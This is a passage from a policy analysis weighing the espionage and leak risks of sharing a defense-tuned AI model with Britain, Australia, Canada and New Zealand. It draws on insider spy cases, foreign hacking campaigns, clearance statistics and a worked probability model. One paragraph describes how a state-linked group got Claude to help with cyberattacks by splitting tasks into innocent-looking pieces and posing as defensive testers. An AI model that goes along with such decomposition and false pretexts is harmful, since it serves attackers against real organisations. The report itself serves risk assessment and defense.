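In each case, whether in government or industry, someone had access without enough supervision. Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. Ortis ran the unit that handled the secrets. Arshad was a student, and nobody stopped him from taking a phone into a top-secret room. The people to worry about with a model are therefore its administrators, their managers, and anyone who can physically reach the machines, regardless of who employs them.

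American investigators played a large part in exposing these people. The FBI alerted Canadian police to Delisle, ran the operation against Wispelaere and discovered that Trenchant's code had leaked. Investigators began to suspect Ortis when they found his messages on Ramos's laptop after Ramos's arrest in the United States. Skeptics in Washington could conclude that the partners are poor at catching their own spies. The cases also show that the United States can already detect some leaks from allied services, and that the partners cooperate when it does.

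### How the United States responded

No partner is publicly known to have lost its general access to American intelligence because of any of these people.

The strain was most visible after Delisle's arrest. A Canadian intelligence official told his sentencing hearing that the damage was severe and that allies might become reluctant to share intelligence. The American ambassador, David Jacobson, acknowledged that Delisle had given away a lot of highly classified material but said cooperation would continue. Canadian newspapers reported that the allies pressed Ottawa to tighten its security. The arrest of Ortis seven years later raised new worries in Ottawa about allied secrets. No cut in sharing is publicly known after either case, and in 2026 Canada's cyber security center received Mythos.

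An older British case is that of Geoffrey Prime, a linguist who worked for GCHQ until 1977 and passed secrets to the Soviet Union for about nine years. Police learned of his spying only in 1982, when his wife told them about it while they were investigating his assaults on girls. A court sentenced him to 38 years in prison. American officials were angry and pressed Britain to use lie detectors at GCHQ. Britain planned a trial of them but eventually dropped the idea, and GCHQ and its American counterpart kept sharing intelligence. The United States is not publicly known to have penalized Britain over the Smith, Khalife or Arshad cases. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to delay giving new models to British testers, it cited the need to secure American systems first, not concern about British spies.

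Australia arguably gained access to American intelligence after the Wispelaere case. In 2004, three years after his sentence, President George W. Bush reportedly ordered agencies to stop using the NOFORN marking to withhold material needed for joint operations from Britain and Australia. The war in Iraq, in which both countries fought, probably influenced that decision far more than the case of one young analyst did.

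On the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury and State departments sanctioned the buyer, Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explained that this was the first use of an American law against trade-secret theft. Less than four months later, Australian agencies and companies joined Project Glasswing in an expansion that Anthropic had worked on with the US government. No US official is known to have cited his case as a reason to leave them out.

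New Zealand's conviction drew no known American response either, which is unsurprising for a soldier who offered base maps to an undercover officer.

This record suggests that a partner will not lose its place over a single bad insider, and that the United States usually responds by demanding better security. The record may be incomplete, though, because an American agency can leave a partner off the distribution list for its most sensitive reports without announcing it. Outsiders would see the partnership continue and not know that the partner had stopped receiving those reports.

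### How far the cases can be trusted

The table includes only detected spies, and detection took years in some of the worst cases. Prime was caught five years after he left GCHQ. A service with no recent cases may be well run, or it may have an undetected spy, as Delisle still was in his second year of spying.

There are also too few cases to rank the partners. If a country detects one insider in a decade, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run average runs from about one case in 400 years to more than five per decade. An American official therefore can't tell from New Zealand's single case whether its forces are safer or riskier than Britain's, which are many times larger.

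Differences in prosecution policy also distort the comparison. Britain charged Arshad under its computer misuse law, so a search for convictions under the Official Secrets Act would miss him. New Zealand used a court martial. American courts dealt with Wispelaere and Williams, so neither appears in a count of Australian convictions. A government may also withdraw someone's clearance rather than hold a trial that it believes would reveal too much. Sentences are also a poor guide to harm, because they reflect each country's laws and the charges prosecutors could prove in public. McBride, who gave documents to journalists, received nearly three times the sentence of the New Zealander who tried to spy for a foreign state.

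## Chinese and Russian targeting of allied defense

A foreign intelligence service can pose as a recruiter to approach potential insiders online, or break into the networks of a defense department and its suppliers. All four partners accuse China of such activity, and courts and technical investigators have confirmed some of it. There is much less public evidence of attempts to steal AI models from a partner. The known cases suggest that intruders will take valuable information from whoever protects it badly, in the United States or elsewhere.

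### AUKUS as a target

The director-general of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, called AUKUS a priority target for intelligence collection, "including by countries we consider friendly", in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (Burgess, 2025). By June 2026 he was calling it the top target for some nations, according to Defence Connect's *AUKUS, defence industry targeted by foreign adversaries, says ASIO boss*.

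Burgess gave the example of a spy who approached an Australian clearance holder online, claiming to work for a consulting company. The spy's service wanted to know about progress on the submarines, Pillar II technologies, the money involved and relations among the three governments. Two years earlier, ASIO had publicly described a foreign spy team that treats Australia as its priority target. The Lowy Institute noted that Burgess used the earlier speech to address the team directly and to warn potential recruits.

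ASIO did not name the service or the person approached in the AUKUS case, so outsiders cannot check its account. But a very similar scheme came before a court in Washington in 2020, when Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés, most from US military and government personnel with clearances. One person he recruited worked on the F-35 fighter program.

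Recruiters can find many potential targets in Australia online. On one professional networking site, more than 35,000 people have profiles that suggest access to sensitive and possibly classified information, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Cyber Daily reported that about 7,000 of them mention defense work, and some name their project, their team and the technologies they use. Close to 400 say they work on AUKUS, or more than 2,000 if the count includes references to submarines and nuclear work. Nearly 2,500 advertise a security clearance, though ASIO head Mike Burgess said the numbers had fallen (Rintoul, *ASIO spy boss Mike Burgess warns espionage at ‘unprecedented levels’*).

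These figures measure exposure, since ASIO has not said how many of the 35,000 were approached. They still suggest that administrators could easily reduce their exposure by not listing a top secret clearance next to experience in running language models. That combination helps foreign intelligence services identify whom to contact about a defense-tuned model.

Spies have searched the hotel rooms of traveling defense employees and approached them at conferences, RNZ (2025) reported, and foreign counterparts have given some of them gifts containing surveillance devices. Burgess named China, Russia and Iran in a July 2025 lecture, according to The Guardian's *Foreign spies are targeting defence employees working on Aukus, Asio boss reveals* (2025), but did not identify the countries behind the new plots he described. He singled out Russia as an aggressive espionage threat. Arab News' *Australia’s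 spy chief warns of ‘aggressive espionage threat’ from Russia* (2025) reported that ASIO had broken up 24 major operations since 2022, more than in the previous eight years combined. ASIO has also started looking more aggressively, so the rise doesn't show how much spying has grown.

According to Burgess, some of the services targeting AUKUS also want to undermine the confidence of Australia's allies. An adversary could therefore benefit from a leak both by using the stolen material and by leading Washington to stop sharing. Refusing Australia a model because foreign spies are interested in AUKUS would give them the second benefit even if they stole nothing.

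### What the A$12.5 billion estimate measures

*The cost of espionage* (2025) estimates that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in 2023–24. ASIO paid the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, to produce the estimate.

The researchers held workshops with ASIO specialists, reviewed known cases and asked agencies how much of their work went into countering spies. Where Australia had no data, they used figures from similar countries. To estimate security spending in a sector such as business, they took its total operating costs, used industry estimates of the share spent on computing and the share of that spent on cybersecurity, and attributed part of the result to espionage.

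The itemized losses come to about A$4.1 billion. The largest is up to A$1.9 billion in profits that businesses lost when state-backed hackers stole their intellectual property. The other A$8.4 billion covers prevention and response, along with cyber incidents at federal agencies. The institute published no breakdown of it because the data are sensitive or classified, so outsiders can't check about two-thirds of the total. Much of the total is also spending on protection, so the estimate would rise if Australia hired more counterintelligence officers, even if foreign services stole nothing more.

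The wording is also odd, because the itemized losses are upper limits ("up to") while the total is a minimum. The institute considers the total an underestimate because many spies go undetected and some of the worst harm cannot be measured in money. Greg Austin, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), found neither a convincing methodology nor a compelling case study, and would have liked the incidents graded by severity. He thinks the main question arising from the estimate is whether ASIO should give commercial espionage a lower priority.

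The estimate has a more serious problem for a decision about a model, because the institute did not put a monetary value on the loss of military advantage, the main harm to fear if a defense-tuned model reached China. It considered an ally's reaction only in a hypothetical case in which the United States cut its funding for Australian research by 10%, which would cost up to A$377 million in the same year. The A$12.5 billion estimate is evidence that Australia takes espionage seriously, but it is little help in judging whether a model would be safe there.

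### The theft from an F-35 subcontractor

In November 2016 a "partner organisation" warned the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) that an intruder had gained control of a small aerospace engineering company's network. The company had about 50 employees and was four levels down the chain of defense contracts, according to SBS News' *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*.

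The government disclosed the theft 11 months later, in October 2017, when a minister said the intruder had "sustained access" (iTnews, *Defence contractor's IT systems breached*). Mitchell Clarke, who had worked on the case for the ASD, gave the details at a conference in Sydney that week. Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* reproduces the fullest account of his talk, first published by the technology site ZDNet.

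One person ran all of the company's computing and had been in the job for nine months. Every server had the same local administrator password, and nobody installed security updates regularly. The intruder got in through a year-old flaw in the company's IT help desk software. That software connected to the file server using an account with control over the whole network, which the intruder could also use to reach other servers and the company's email. The intruder could have got in more easily, because some of the company's internet-facing services still had their default logins, with "admin" or "guest" as both username and password.

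The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data, according to SecurityWeek. The stolen files included technical data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport plane, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. One diagram of a new ship was detailed enough to show that the captain's chair was a meter from the navigator's.

Accounts differ on how long the intruder had access before the ASD found out. ZDNet reported three months, while Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *ASD Case Study highlights serious gaps in cybersecurity by defence contractors* reported five. By ZDNet's own dates, the intruder gained access by mid-July 2016, began copying files about two weeks later and remained undiscovered until November, a period of roughly four months.

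The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense body, said the data was commercially sensitive but unclassified, although headlines called it "secret" and "top secret". US arms-export rules still applied to it. The weights of a defense-tuned model could likewise be valuable enough for Washington to control, yet be held without the guards and isolated networks that classified material requires.

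Nobody has publicly established who carried out the intrusion. The intruder used a tool popular with Chinese criminals, but others could have used it too. According to the National Law Review, the ASD had not identified the hacker or ruled out a foreign state. The case therefore does little to establish Chinese targeting, though it is very good evidence that a company could hold American military data with almost no security and not notice the theft. The 30 gigabytes taken is about the size of a language model with 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards but large enough to be useful.

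The response also had problems. The investigators reached the company the day after the tip but had brought no official credentials, and the staff doubted that they were from the government. Calls to the official hotline did not at first resolve those doubts. The investigators eventually persuaded the staff to let them leave with hard drives full of the company's backups, but a competent impostor might have been able to do the same.

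### Supplier rules since the theft

Clarke said the company had obtained approval to handle American export-controlled data. He said an application was usually two or three pages long, with only basic questions about security. He thought Australian contracts should specify which protections a supplier needs.

Australia moved in that direction in 2019, when it overhauled the Defence Industry Security Program, its membership scheme for companies doing sensitive defense work. Members must meet a cybersecurity standard and report on their security every year. Defence has since pushed them toward the Essential Eight, the ASD's list of basic protections, which includes prompt updates and tight limits on administrator accounts. Those two measures alone would have made the 2016 theft much harder. But in 2021 Australia's auditor-general found that Defence was only partly effective at making sure contractors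 met the program's requirements.

The United States went further in November 2025, when the Pentagon began phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. It requires suppliers to show that they protect sensitive unclassified information, in many cases by passing an outside assessment. It also applies to foreign subcontractors that handle such information under Pentagon contracts. Britain and Canada introduced their own certification schemes in 2025.

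These rules leave a gap for models. The American certification comes through a Pentagon contract, so it would not automatically apply to an Australian company that received a model under the AUKUS exemption for work on an Australian contract. The company's approval as an authorized user does not fill the gap, because the State Department treats cybersecurity standards as outside the exemption's scope. Even a perfect score on the Essential Eight indicates only sound basic security, well short of what it takes to stop a major intelligence service.

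### The tests of Australian bases

In October 2026 a media report claimed that undercover US agents had entered restricted areas of Australian military bases during security audits and found critical shortcomings. *Marles acknowledges base security failures* (Blenkin, 2026) reports the reply from Richard Marles, the defense minister. He said there were limits to what he could discuss, but that Australia works closely on base security with American agencies, including the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, and had been increasing security at all its bases.

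Despite the headline, Marles neither confirmed any particular failure nor denied the report in the remarks quoted. Neither government has published the audits, so the public does not know which bases the agents entered or whether they got near computers that hold secrets. Marles had been more forthcoming after Kira Korolev's arrest, when he said audits had found no significant secret among the material she accessed, according to The Nightly's *Kira Korolev*.

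If the report is accurate, it matters most for a US-run enclave inside an Australian base. If undercover agents can get past the base's fence, the enclave's security depends more on its inner doors and guards. But the report is also mildly reassuring for Washington, because it suggests that American agencies can inspect Australian sites themselves rather than rely on Canberra's assurances.

### Britain

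MI5, Britain's domestic security service, began warning about fake recruiters before ASIO published its counts. In 2021 it said fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. In October 2023 its director-general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Two years later MI5 sent Parliament an alert about two recruiter profiles on LinkedIn that it connected to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

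MI5 counted approaches, while ASIO counted people who are easy to find, so their figures can't show which country is targeted more. MI5 has not published the data behind its figures.

The best-known breach of a British defense supplier came to light in May 2024. Grant Shapps, then defense secretary, told Parliament that an intruder had breached a contractor-run payroll system for the armed forces. The system held the names and bank details of up to 272,000 serving and former personnel, and some home addresses. It was separate from the defense ministry's main network, and the first inquiries found no sign that anyone had removed data. Shapps said there was evidence of failings by the contractor and that he could not rule out a foreign state's involvement. The press reported that officials suspected China, but Shapps did not name it, and no public technical report or court case has shown who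 was responsible.

Courts have established more about Russia. In 2025 an Old Bailey judge sentenced six Bulgarians who had spied for Russia from Britain. Among other things, they had planned to use phone-interception equipment outside a US base in Stuttgart, Germany, where they believed Ukrainian troops were training on Patriot air defense missiles. Denying Britain American technology would not have affected that plan, because its target was an American base in Germany.

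The technical evidence on Russian hacking is also strong. In May 2025, agencies from 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, published details of a campaign by Russian military intelligence against Western logistics and technology companies involved in aid to Ukraine. The hackers guessed passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited known flaws. These ordinary methods would also work against a contractor with accounts on a hosted model.

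### Canada and New Zealand

In its assessment for 2025 and 2026, Canada's cyber security center called China the most sophisticated and active state cyber threat to Canada. It said Chinese hackers had compromised at least 20 networks linked to federal departments and agencies over several years, and that officials had dealt with all the compromises they knew of. The center did not publish enough for outsiders to verify the count.

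It gave more technical detail about a breach at a Canadian telecommunications company. In February 2025, hackers it considered almost certainly Chinese took configuration files from three of the company's network devices and altered at least one to collect traffic. They used a flaw that the manufacturer had disclosed 16 months earlier, in October 2023. The company was presumably far larger than the Australian subcontractor, but its neglect was comparable.

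Research bodies are also targets. In 2014 Canada publicly blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for breaking into its National Research Council, which works on aerospace among other fields. In 2020 the British, Canadian and American cyber agencies accused Russian intelligence of trying to steal coronavirus vaccine research in all three countries. Canada's security service also concluded that a scientist at the high-security laboratory in Winnipeg had passed information to Chinese institutions. The laboratory dismissed her and her husband in 2021. No criminal charges are publicly known, so no court has tested the security service's finding.

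New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service said in 2025 that the country faced its most challenging security environment of recent times and named China as the most active state behind the foreign activity it sees. In 2024, the government blamed a Chinese state-backed group for a 2021 intrusion into two bodies that serve Parliament. These assessments suggest that foreign services target New Zealand despite its small size.

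### AI developers and their staff

The fake consultancy that Burgess described is the closest Australian example of spies looking for AI. Its approach covered all of Pillar II, which includes AI, and much else, but ASIO did not say that the spies asked for a model. Britain's McCallum listed AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology as fields in which companies risked losing their work to China. He gave the warning alongside the other Five Eyes security chiefs in California, where they had gone to talk to technology companies.

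The strongest evidence comes from the United States. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with companies in China, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, but no model weights. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its filters had blocked malicious emails sent to its employees by a suspected Chinese group posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help.

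In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic published no proof of who the hackers were. The hackers had to trick Claude by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and claiming to be doing defensive testing. A defense-tuned model refuses less and might not have required these tricks, so such groups might want to steal one.

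These are American companies, and a developer's headquarters will remain the obvious place to steal a frontier model whatever happens with allies.

### The weakest partner or the richest target

The Australian Cyber Security Centre reported in its *ACSC Threat Report 2017* that as main targets became harder to break into, intruders turned to companies with trusted access to them. In one example, an intruder entered a construction services company through an account the company had created for its IT provider. The centre was also dealing with Cloud Hopper, a global campaign against IT providers. In 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, who have not stood trial, over that campaign, and all four Five Eyes partners of the US joined in blaming China.

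The centre rated the risk of a support arrangement as low if the provider's staff worked inside the customer's isolated network, and extreme if nothing separated the two companies' networks. An ally that hired a contractor to maintain a model's servers would have to choose among the same arrangements.

Other intruders targeted major contractors directly. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in Los Angeles in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data from Boeing and other American contractors. Chinese hackers had also obtained top secret F-35 data before the Australian theft became public, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and cited by Fortune (2017). Excluding Australian subcontractors would therefore not have kept the F-35's secrets safe.

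| Target | Way in | Public evidence of who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and other US contractors | Direct, with help from Su in Canada | Guilty plea |
| Customers of global IT providers | Through the providers | US charges; joint accusation by allies |
| Australian aerospace subcontractor | Direct, through an old flaw | None; culprit unknown |
| British armed forces payroll | Through a contractor's system | None published; ministers did not rule out a state |
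| An Australian defense project | Attempts on both a restricted defense network and a contractor | ASIO's statement; country not named |
| Critical networks in the United States | Hackers' infrastructure included computers in Australia | ASIO's statement; country not named |

The attempt on the Australian defense project is the most telling case, if ASIO's account is right, because a single intelligence service sought the project's data through both the well-protected network and a less protected contractor. In the last case in the table, hackers used computers in one allied country to reach another. ASIO discovered this and helped the Americans stop it.

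The known cases are a biased sample because governments choose which breaches to disclose. Australia described its subcontractor's failure in embarrassing detail, but another government might have kept quiet. Poorly protected companies are also less likely to notice an intruder, so the known cases may understate how often attackers get in through the weakest supplier.

One poorly secured organization would also be a greater risk for a model than for an aircraft. Each F-35 supplier holds only part of the design, but every organization with a model's weights has the whole model, so a thief needs to breach only one.

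## Estimating the risk each added government brings

Opponents of a release often start with how many people an ally would add. Simple arithmetic can turn that number into a risk estimate and show which assumptions affect it most. The clearance counts below come from official records where they exist. The user numbers, leak rates and damage figures are illustrative assumptions, which readers can replace if they have better ones.

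### Cleared people in each country

The newest known public count of people eligible for a security clearance across the whole US government is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning an agency had briefed them into classified work. About 1.38 million were eligible at the Top Secret level, more than a third of them contractors.

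More recent official figures cover only the Pentagon. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, put the number of people eligible for access to classified information there at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. The underlying series, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies but includes people who have left their jobs and remain eligible. The number of people with access is the better figure to use, because someone who left in 2024 cannot leak a model installed in 2026.

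Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, reported 344,014 active clearances at the end of June 2021 in its *Annual Update 2020–21* (2021), down from 414,070 a year earlier. The fall of about 70,000 came from a clean-up of its records, which suggests how rough such totals can be. A real estimate should use the newer updates linked from AGSVA's *Key performance indicators* page, which run to 2025–26. It should also account for the Australian Department of Defence's (2025) announcement in November 2025 that an authority within ASIO would handle the country's highest clearance. AGSVA's totals may therefore exclude some of the people with the most sensitive access.

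Britain keeps its total number of security clearance holders secret. *Decision notice* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's information regulator, upheld the Cabinet Office's refusal to release vetting figures for 2023. The Cabinet Office had argued that the figures could help reveal how many people hold clearances, "who could in turn be targeted". It also admitted that it did not know the outcome of some cases, because the departments that decide them do not always report back.

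Published figures still allow a rough upper limit on the number of people who hold Developed Vetting, Britain's most thorough clearance. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives an average of 17,900 Developed Vetting cases a year, and holders normally come up for renewal after seven years. That implies at most about 125,000 holders, or 143,000 if every renewal was delayed by a year, as most were from July 2022.

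New Zealand's domestic security service reported an average of 579 clearance applications a month in the year to June 2025 (NZSIS, 2025). Figures from the country's defense force imply that roughly 12,000 of its own staff held a current clearance in March 2024 (NZDF, 2024). Canada has no known public total of clearance holders.

| Country | Best public figure | Date | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
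| United States | 2,949,756 in access | October 2019 | Old; newer figures cover only the Pentagon |
| Britain | At most about 125,000 with Developed Vetting | Based on cases from 2018 to 2022 | Inferred from yearly cases; excludes lower clearances |
| Australia | 344,014 active clearances | June 2021 | Newer updates exist; top clearances have since moved |
| New Zealand | Roughly 12,000 defense staff | March 2024 | Inferred; excludes other agencies |
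| Canada | None known | | |

These figures can't be used to rank the five governments because they cover different levels and dates. Even the American data, the fullest of the five, have "significant data reliability issues", according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

A defense-tuned model would have far fewer users than any of these totals. Clearance holders include mechanics, guards and clerks, and in Australia the tax office and the welfare agency are among the largest sponsors of clearances. When the NSA first tried Britain's Tempora system, it gave accounts to 300 analysts. A partner would probably start with a similar number of accounts and grow to a few thousand if the model proved useful.

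### The formula

If government i has n users, and each has the same small chance h of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak in T years is:

P = 1 − exp(−T × Σ n·h)

The probability that one user goes a year without leaking is 1 − h. For n users over T years, the probability of no leak is (1 − h)^(n × T), which is almost exactly exp(−T × n·h) when h is small. The Σ adds up n·h across the governments, and subtracting the exponential from 1 gives the probability of at least one leak. The expected number of leaks is T × Σ n·h.

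A leak here means that a user deliberately gives an outsider prompts, answers or a working login. A low value for h, the chance that a given user leaks in a year, is one in a million, and a high value is one in 100,000. Among the 2.9 million Americans who had access to classified information in 2019, those rates would produce about three and 30 leakers a year, respectively. American prosecutors bring a handful of such cases in a typical year, so the low value is close to the rate at which leakers are caught, while the high value assumes that many are not.

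### A worked estimate for users

Suppose the United States has 20,000 users, fewer than 1% of the people it has given access to classified information. Britain has 2,000, Australia and Canada have 1,000 each, and New Zealand has 200. The period is five years, long enough to cover several versions of the model.

For a US-only release at the low rate, the expected number of leaks is 5 × 20,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. Britain's 2,000 users raise the expected number to 0.11 and the chance to 10.4%. The same calculation gives the remaining rows.

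| Illustrative release | Total users | Chance of a leak in 5 years, low h | Chance of a leak in 5 years, high h |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 20,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Plus Britain | 22,000 | 10.4% | 66.7% |
| Plus Australia | 23,000 | 10.9% | 68.3% |
| Plus Canada | 24,000 | 11.3% | 69.9% |
| Plus New Zealand | 24,200 | 11.4% | 70.2% |

Together, the four partners add about two percentage points to the risk of a leak at the low rate and seven at the high rate. With the United States alone, the risk is more than 50 points higher at the high rate than at the low one. Improving the supervision of American users would therefore do more to reduce this kind of leak than excluding New Zealand.

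The chance of at least one leak can be a misleading measure when the baseline is high. If the United States alone expected five leaks, that chance would already be 99.3%. Adding the same partners would raise it to only 99.8%, even though the expected number of leaks would rise from 5 to about 6. The expected number is the better measure for leaks by users, because each one exposes different secrets. The partners raise the expected number by 21% at either rate.

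That 21% depends on a large American user base. In a pilot with only 2,000 American users and the same 4,200 partner users, the partners would account for two-thirds of the expected leaks, and adding them would roughly triple the risk.

### Whether partners' users are equally likely to leak

The table uses the same h for all five countries, which is convenient but may be wrong, because their vetting systems differ in how soon they would detect that a cleared person had become a risk.

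The United States has largely replaced its periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which automatically checks records and alerts security staff. Australia planned something similar, but the government dropped continuous assessment from its new vetting system in November 2023, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Britain's National Audit Office found that the vetting service there had missed its target for scheduled checks between renewals since the start of 2018–19. If a British official's debts or loyalties changed in the third year of a clearance, the change could therefore go unnoticed for longer than it would for an American official.

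The American system has weaknesses too. The Performance Accountability Council estimated that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start work before it is finished. The number of pending investigations prompted by continuous vetting alerts also rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

There are too few known cases to tell whether British or Australian users leak more often than American ones. With these user numbers, adding all four partners would double the expected number of leaks only if partner users were nearly five times as likely to leak as American ones. If they were ten times as likely, the five-year chance of a leak at the low American rate would be about 27%, up from 9.5% with American users alone. The table above therefore offers little reassurance if a tenfold gap is plausible.

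### Counting copies of the weights

Users with hosted access cannot copy the weights. In an estimate of the risk that the model itself is stolen, n is therefore the number of sites that store the weights, and s, the yearly chance of a theft at each site, replaces h.

The American record is a loose guide to s. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, copied the agency's hacking tools from a backup and gave them to WikiLeaks. An internal review concluded that if a hostile state had taken the tools without publishing them, the CIA might still not have known. That same year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and how it got them is not publicly known. Counting Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant, three American organizations lost such tools in about a decade. If 30 American organizations held comparable tools, which is a guess, the rate would be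 about 1% per organization per year. That rate lies between the low value of 0.1% and the high value of 2% for s.

Now suppose five American sites hold the weights, along with two in Britain, two in Australia, and one each in Canada and New Zealand.

| Illustrative release of weights | Total sites | Chance of theft in 5 years, low s | Chance of theft in 5 years, high s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 5 | 2.5% | 39.3% |
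| Plus Britain | 7 | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| Plus Australia | 9 | 4.4% | 59.3% |
| Plus Canada | 10 | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| Plus New Zealand | 11 | 5.4% | 66.7% |

Adding the four governments raises the expected number of user leaks by 21% but the expected number of weight thefts by 120%. The contrast is clearest for New Zealand, which has fewer than 1% of the users but 9% of the sites. A country that keeps its own copy of the model needs at least one data center, however few analysts it has.

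If the partners used models hosted in the United States, the number of sites would stay at five and the chance of theft would stay at the value in the first row. If there were 20 American sites instead of five, the partners' six sites would add only 30% to the expected number of thefts.

**Administrators.** Part of s comes from the people who run each site. If ten administrators had the high user rate of one in 100,000, they would contribute only 0.01% a year, a tenth of the low value of s, and most of the risk would come from outsiders breaking in. But an administrator who can copy a whole model is worth far more effort to a recruiter than an ordinary user is, so using the same h for both probably understates the risk from administrators. At a rate of one in 1,000, the ten administrators would add one percentage point a year at each site.

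Someone also has to watch what administrators do. ANAO found that the Australian defense department had no program to monitor and review privileged users of its new vetting system, which holds the private details of people with security clearances. The department agreed to fix the problem, but a supplier would be right to ask whether privileged users would be monitored on any server that held a model.

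### When thefts are not independent

Adding up the risk at each site works if thefts are independent of each other, but intelligence services choose their targets. Suppose a service plans one serious operation, which would have a 5% chance of success against a site in four of the five countries, including the United States, and a 15% chance in the fifth. If the service knows which site is weakest, it attacks that one. Adding the three partners that are as secure as the United States then leaves the risk at 5%, while adding the weaker partner raises it to 15%.

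If the service instead attacks one site in each country, and the attempts are independent, its overall chance of success is about 31%, and every partner adds to that chance. A real adversary probably falls between these two cases, since it has limited staff and does not know exactly how good each site's defenses are. ASIO has described a service that tried to reach one Australian project through both a restricted network and a contractor, which suggests that at least some services try more than one route.

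The right precautions depend on how an adversary chooses its targets. If it attacks only the weakest site, raising that site's security to the level of the others removes all the added risk, while excluding a well-defended partner does not reduce it. If it attacks every site, each additional copy adds risk even when all sites meet the standard. The weakest site may belong to an American contractor, in which case adding partners does not increase the risk from an adversary that attacks only the weakest site.

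If all 11 sites run the same server software, one flaw could expose them all to theft. Suppose the chance that such a flaw leads to a theft somewhere is 1% a year, whether or not any partner has a copy. At the low value of s, the five-year chance of theft would be 7.2% for the United States alone and 10% with all four partners. The partners would add about the same number of percentage points as before, but they would no longer double the total.

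However, if connecting the partners introduces the flaw, the extra 1% should be counted as risk they add. This could happen if a coalition network built for the release linked American servers to systems they had never been connected to. The formula cannot show which case applies, so someone has to examine the network design.

One theft of a model's weights usually does most of the damage, so losing several copies is not much worse than losing one. But each country's prompts reveal different secrets, so a shared flaw that exposed five countries' logs at once could be far worse than five separate leaks by individual users, even though the formula would count it as a single event.

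### Jack Teixeira and the American baseline

Any estimate of the risk from partner governments needs a comparable estimate for the United States, because Americans leak secrets too. Jack Teixeira, a young airman who maintained computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, began sharing classified information with members of an online chat group in 2022. At first he typed out text, and later he posted photographs of documents. The material spread, newspapers reported on it in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him within days. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

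Some of the leaked secrets were about allies, including British special forces in Ukraine, a Russian fighter nearly shooting down a British surveillance aircraft, and South Korean officials' private discussions about supplying ammunition. As with the Snowden files, better security in the allies' own offices would not have prevented the leak.

The case also shows how easy it is to undercount n in the formula. Teixeira's job was to keep the network running, and he did not need those documents to do it. If a model's prompts and answers are stored on a network that 100,000 people can search, then n for that material is 100,000, not just the 20,000 who have accounts. At the low value of h, that alone would raise the US-only chance of a leak from 9.5% to 39%. An ally sending its prompts to an American host should ask who can read the stored copies, because they may outnumber the model's users.

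Supervision failed as well. Air Force investigators found that people in his unit saw him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read and did not report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. A low h depends partly on colleagues reporting what they see, and the United States has no particular advantage in that.

Teixeira's leak does not show that Americans are more likely to leak than the partners' staff, because far more Americans have access to classified material. It is also weak evidence about the risk to model weights, since he took documents and had no known access to anything like a model.

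### Whether partners add much risk

People who favor release can point out that partners would make up only about 17% of users in the worked example, and that the United States already accepts the risk from the other 83%. Partner staff also already see a good deal of American intelligence, so a spy among them could do serious harm without a model. On this view, it would make no sense on security grounds to refuse Britain over its 2,000 accounts while opening another 2,000 at American contractors.

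Opponents can reply that much of the risk a government adds doesn't depend on how many users it has. Each government has its own courts, disclosure laws and inquiries, any of which could legally make details of the model public. New Zealand's release of its Arcadia briefings, for example, revealed more about that project than Australia had been willing to say. Each government also hires its own maintenance companies and cloud suppliers, and foreign intelligence services already have officers working against it.

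Adding a fixed yearly risk, g, to the formula for each government that joins can account for this objection. Suppose g is 0.1%. At the low value of h, New Zealand's 200 users contribute 0.02% a year, so g is five times as large as the risk from its users. Including g roughly doubles the four partners' combined contribution and raises the five-year chance of a leak from 11.4% to 13%. At the high value of h, g hardly matters for Britain, whose users alone contribute 2% a year.

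The disagreement is largely about the size of g, which nobody has measured. It would be largest where a partner set up new servers and hired new contractors, and smallest where its analysts logged in to an existing American system from offices that already handle American secrets. That makes the first argument fairly convincing for hosted access and the second more convincing for sharing weights. In the example, the partners have six sites and the Americans have five, so the size of the American workforce does not rule out a large added risk.

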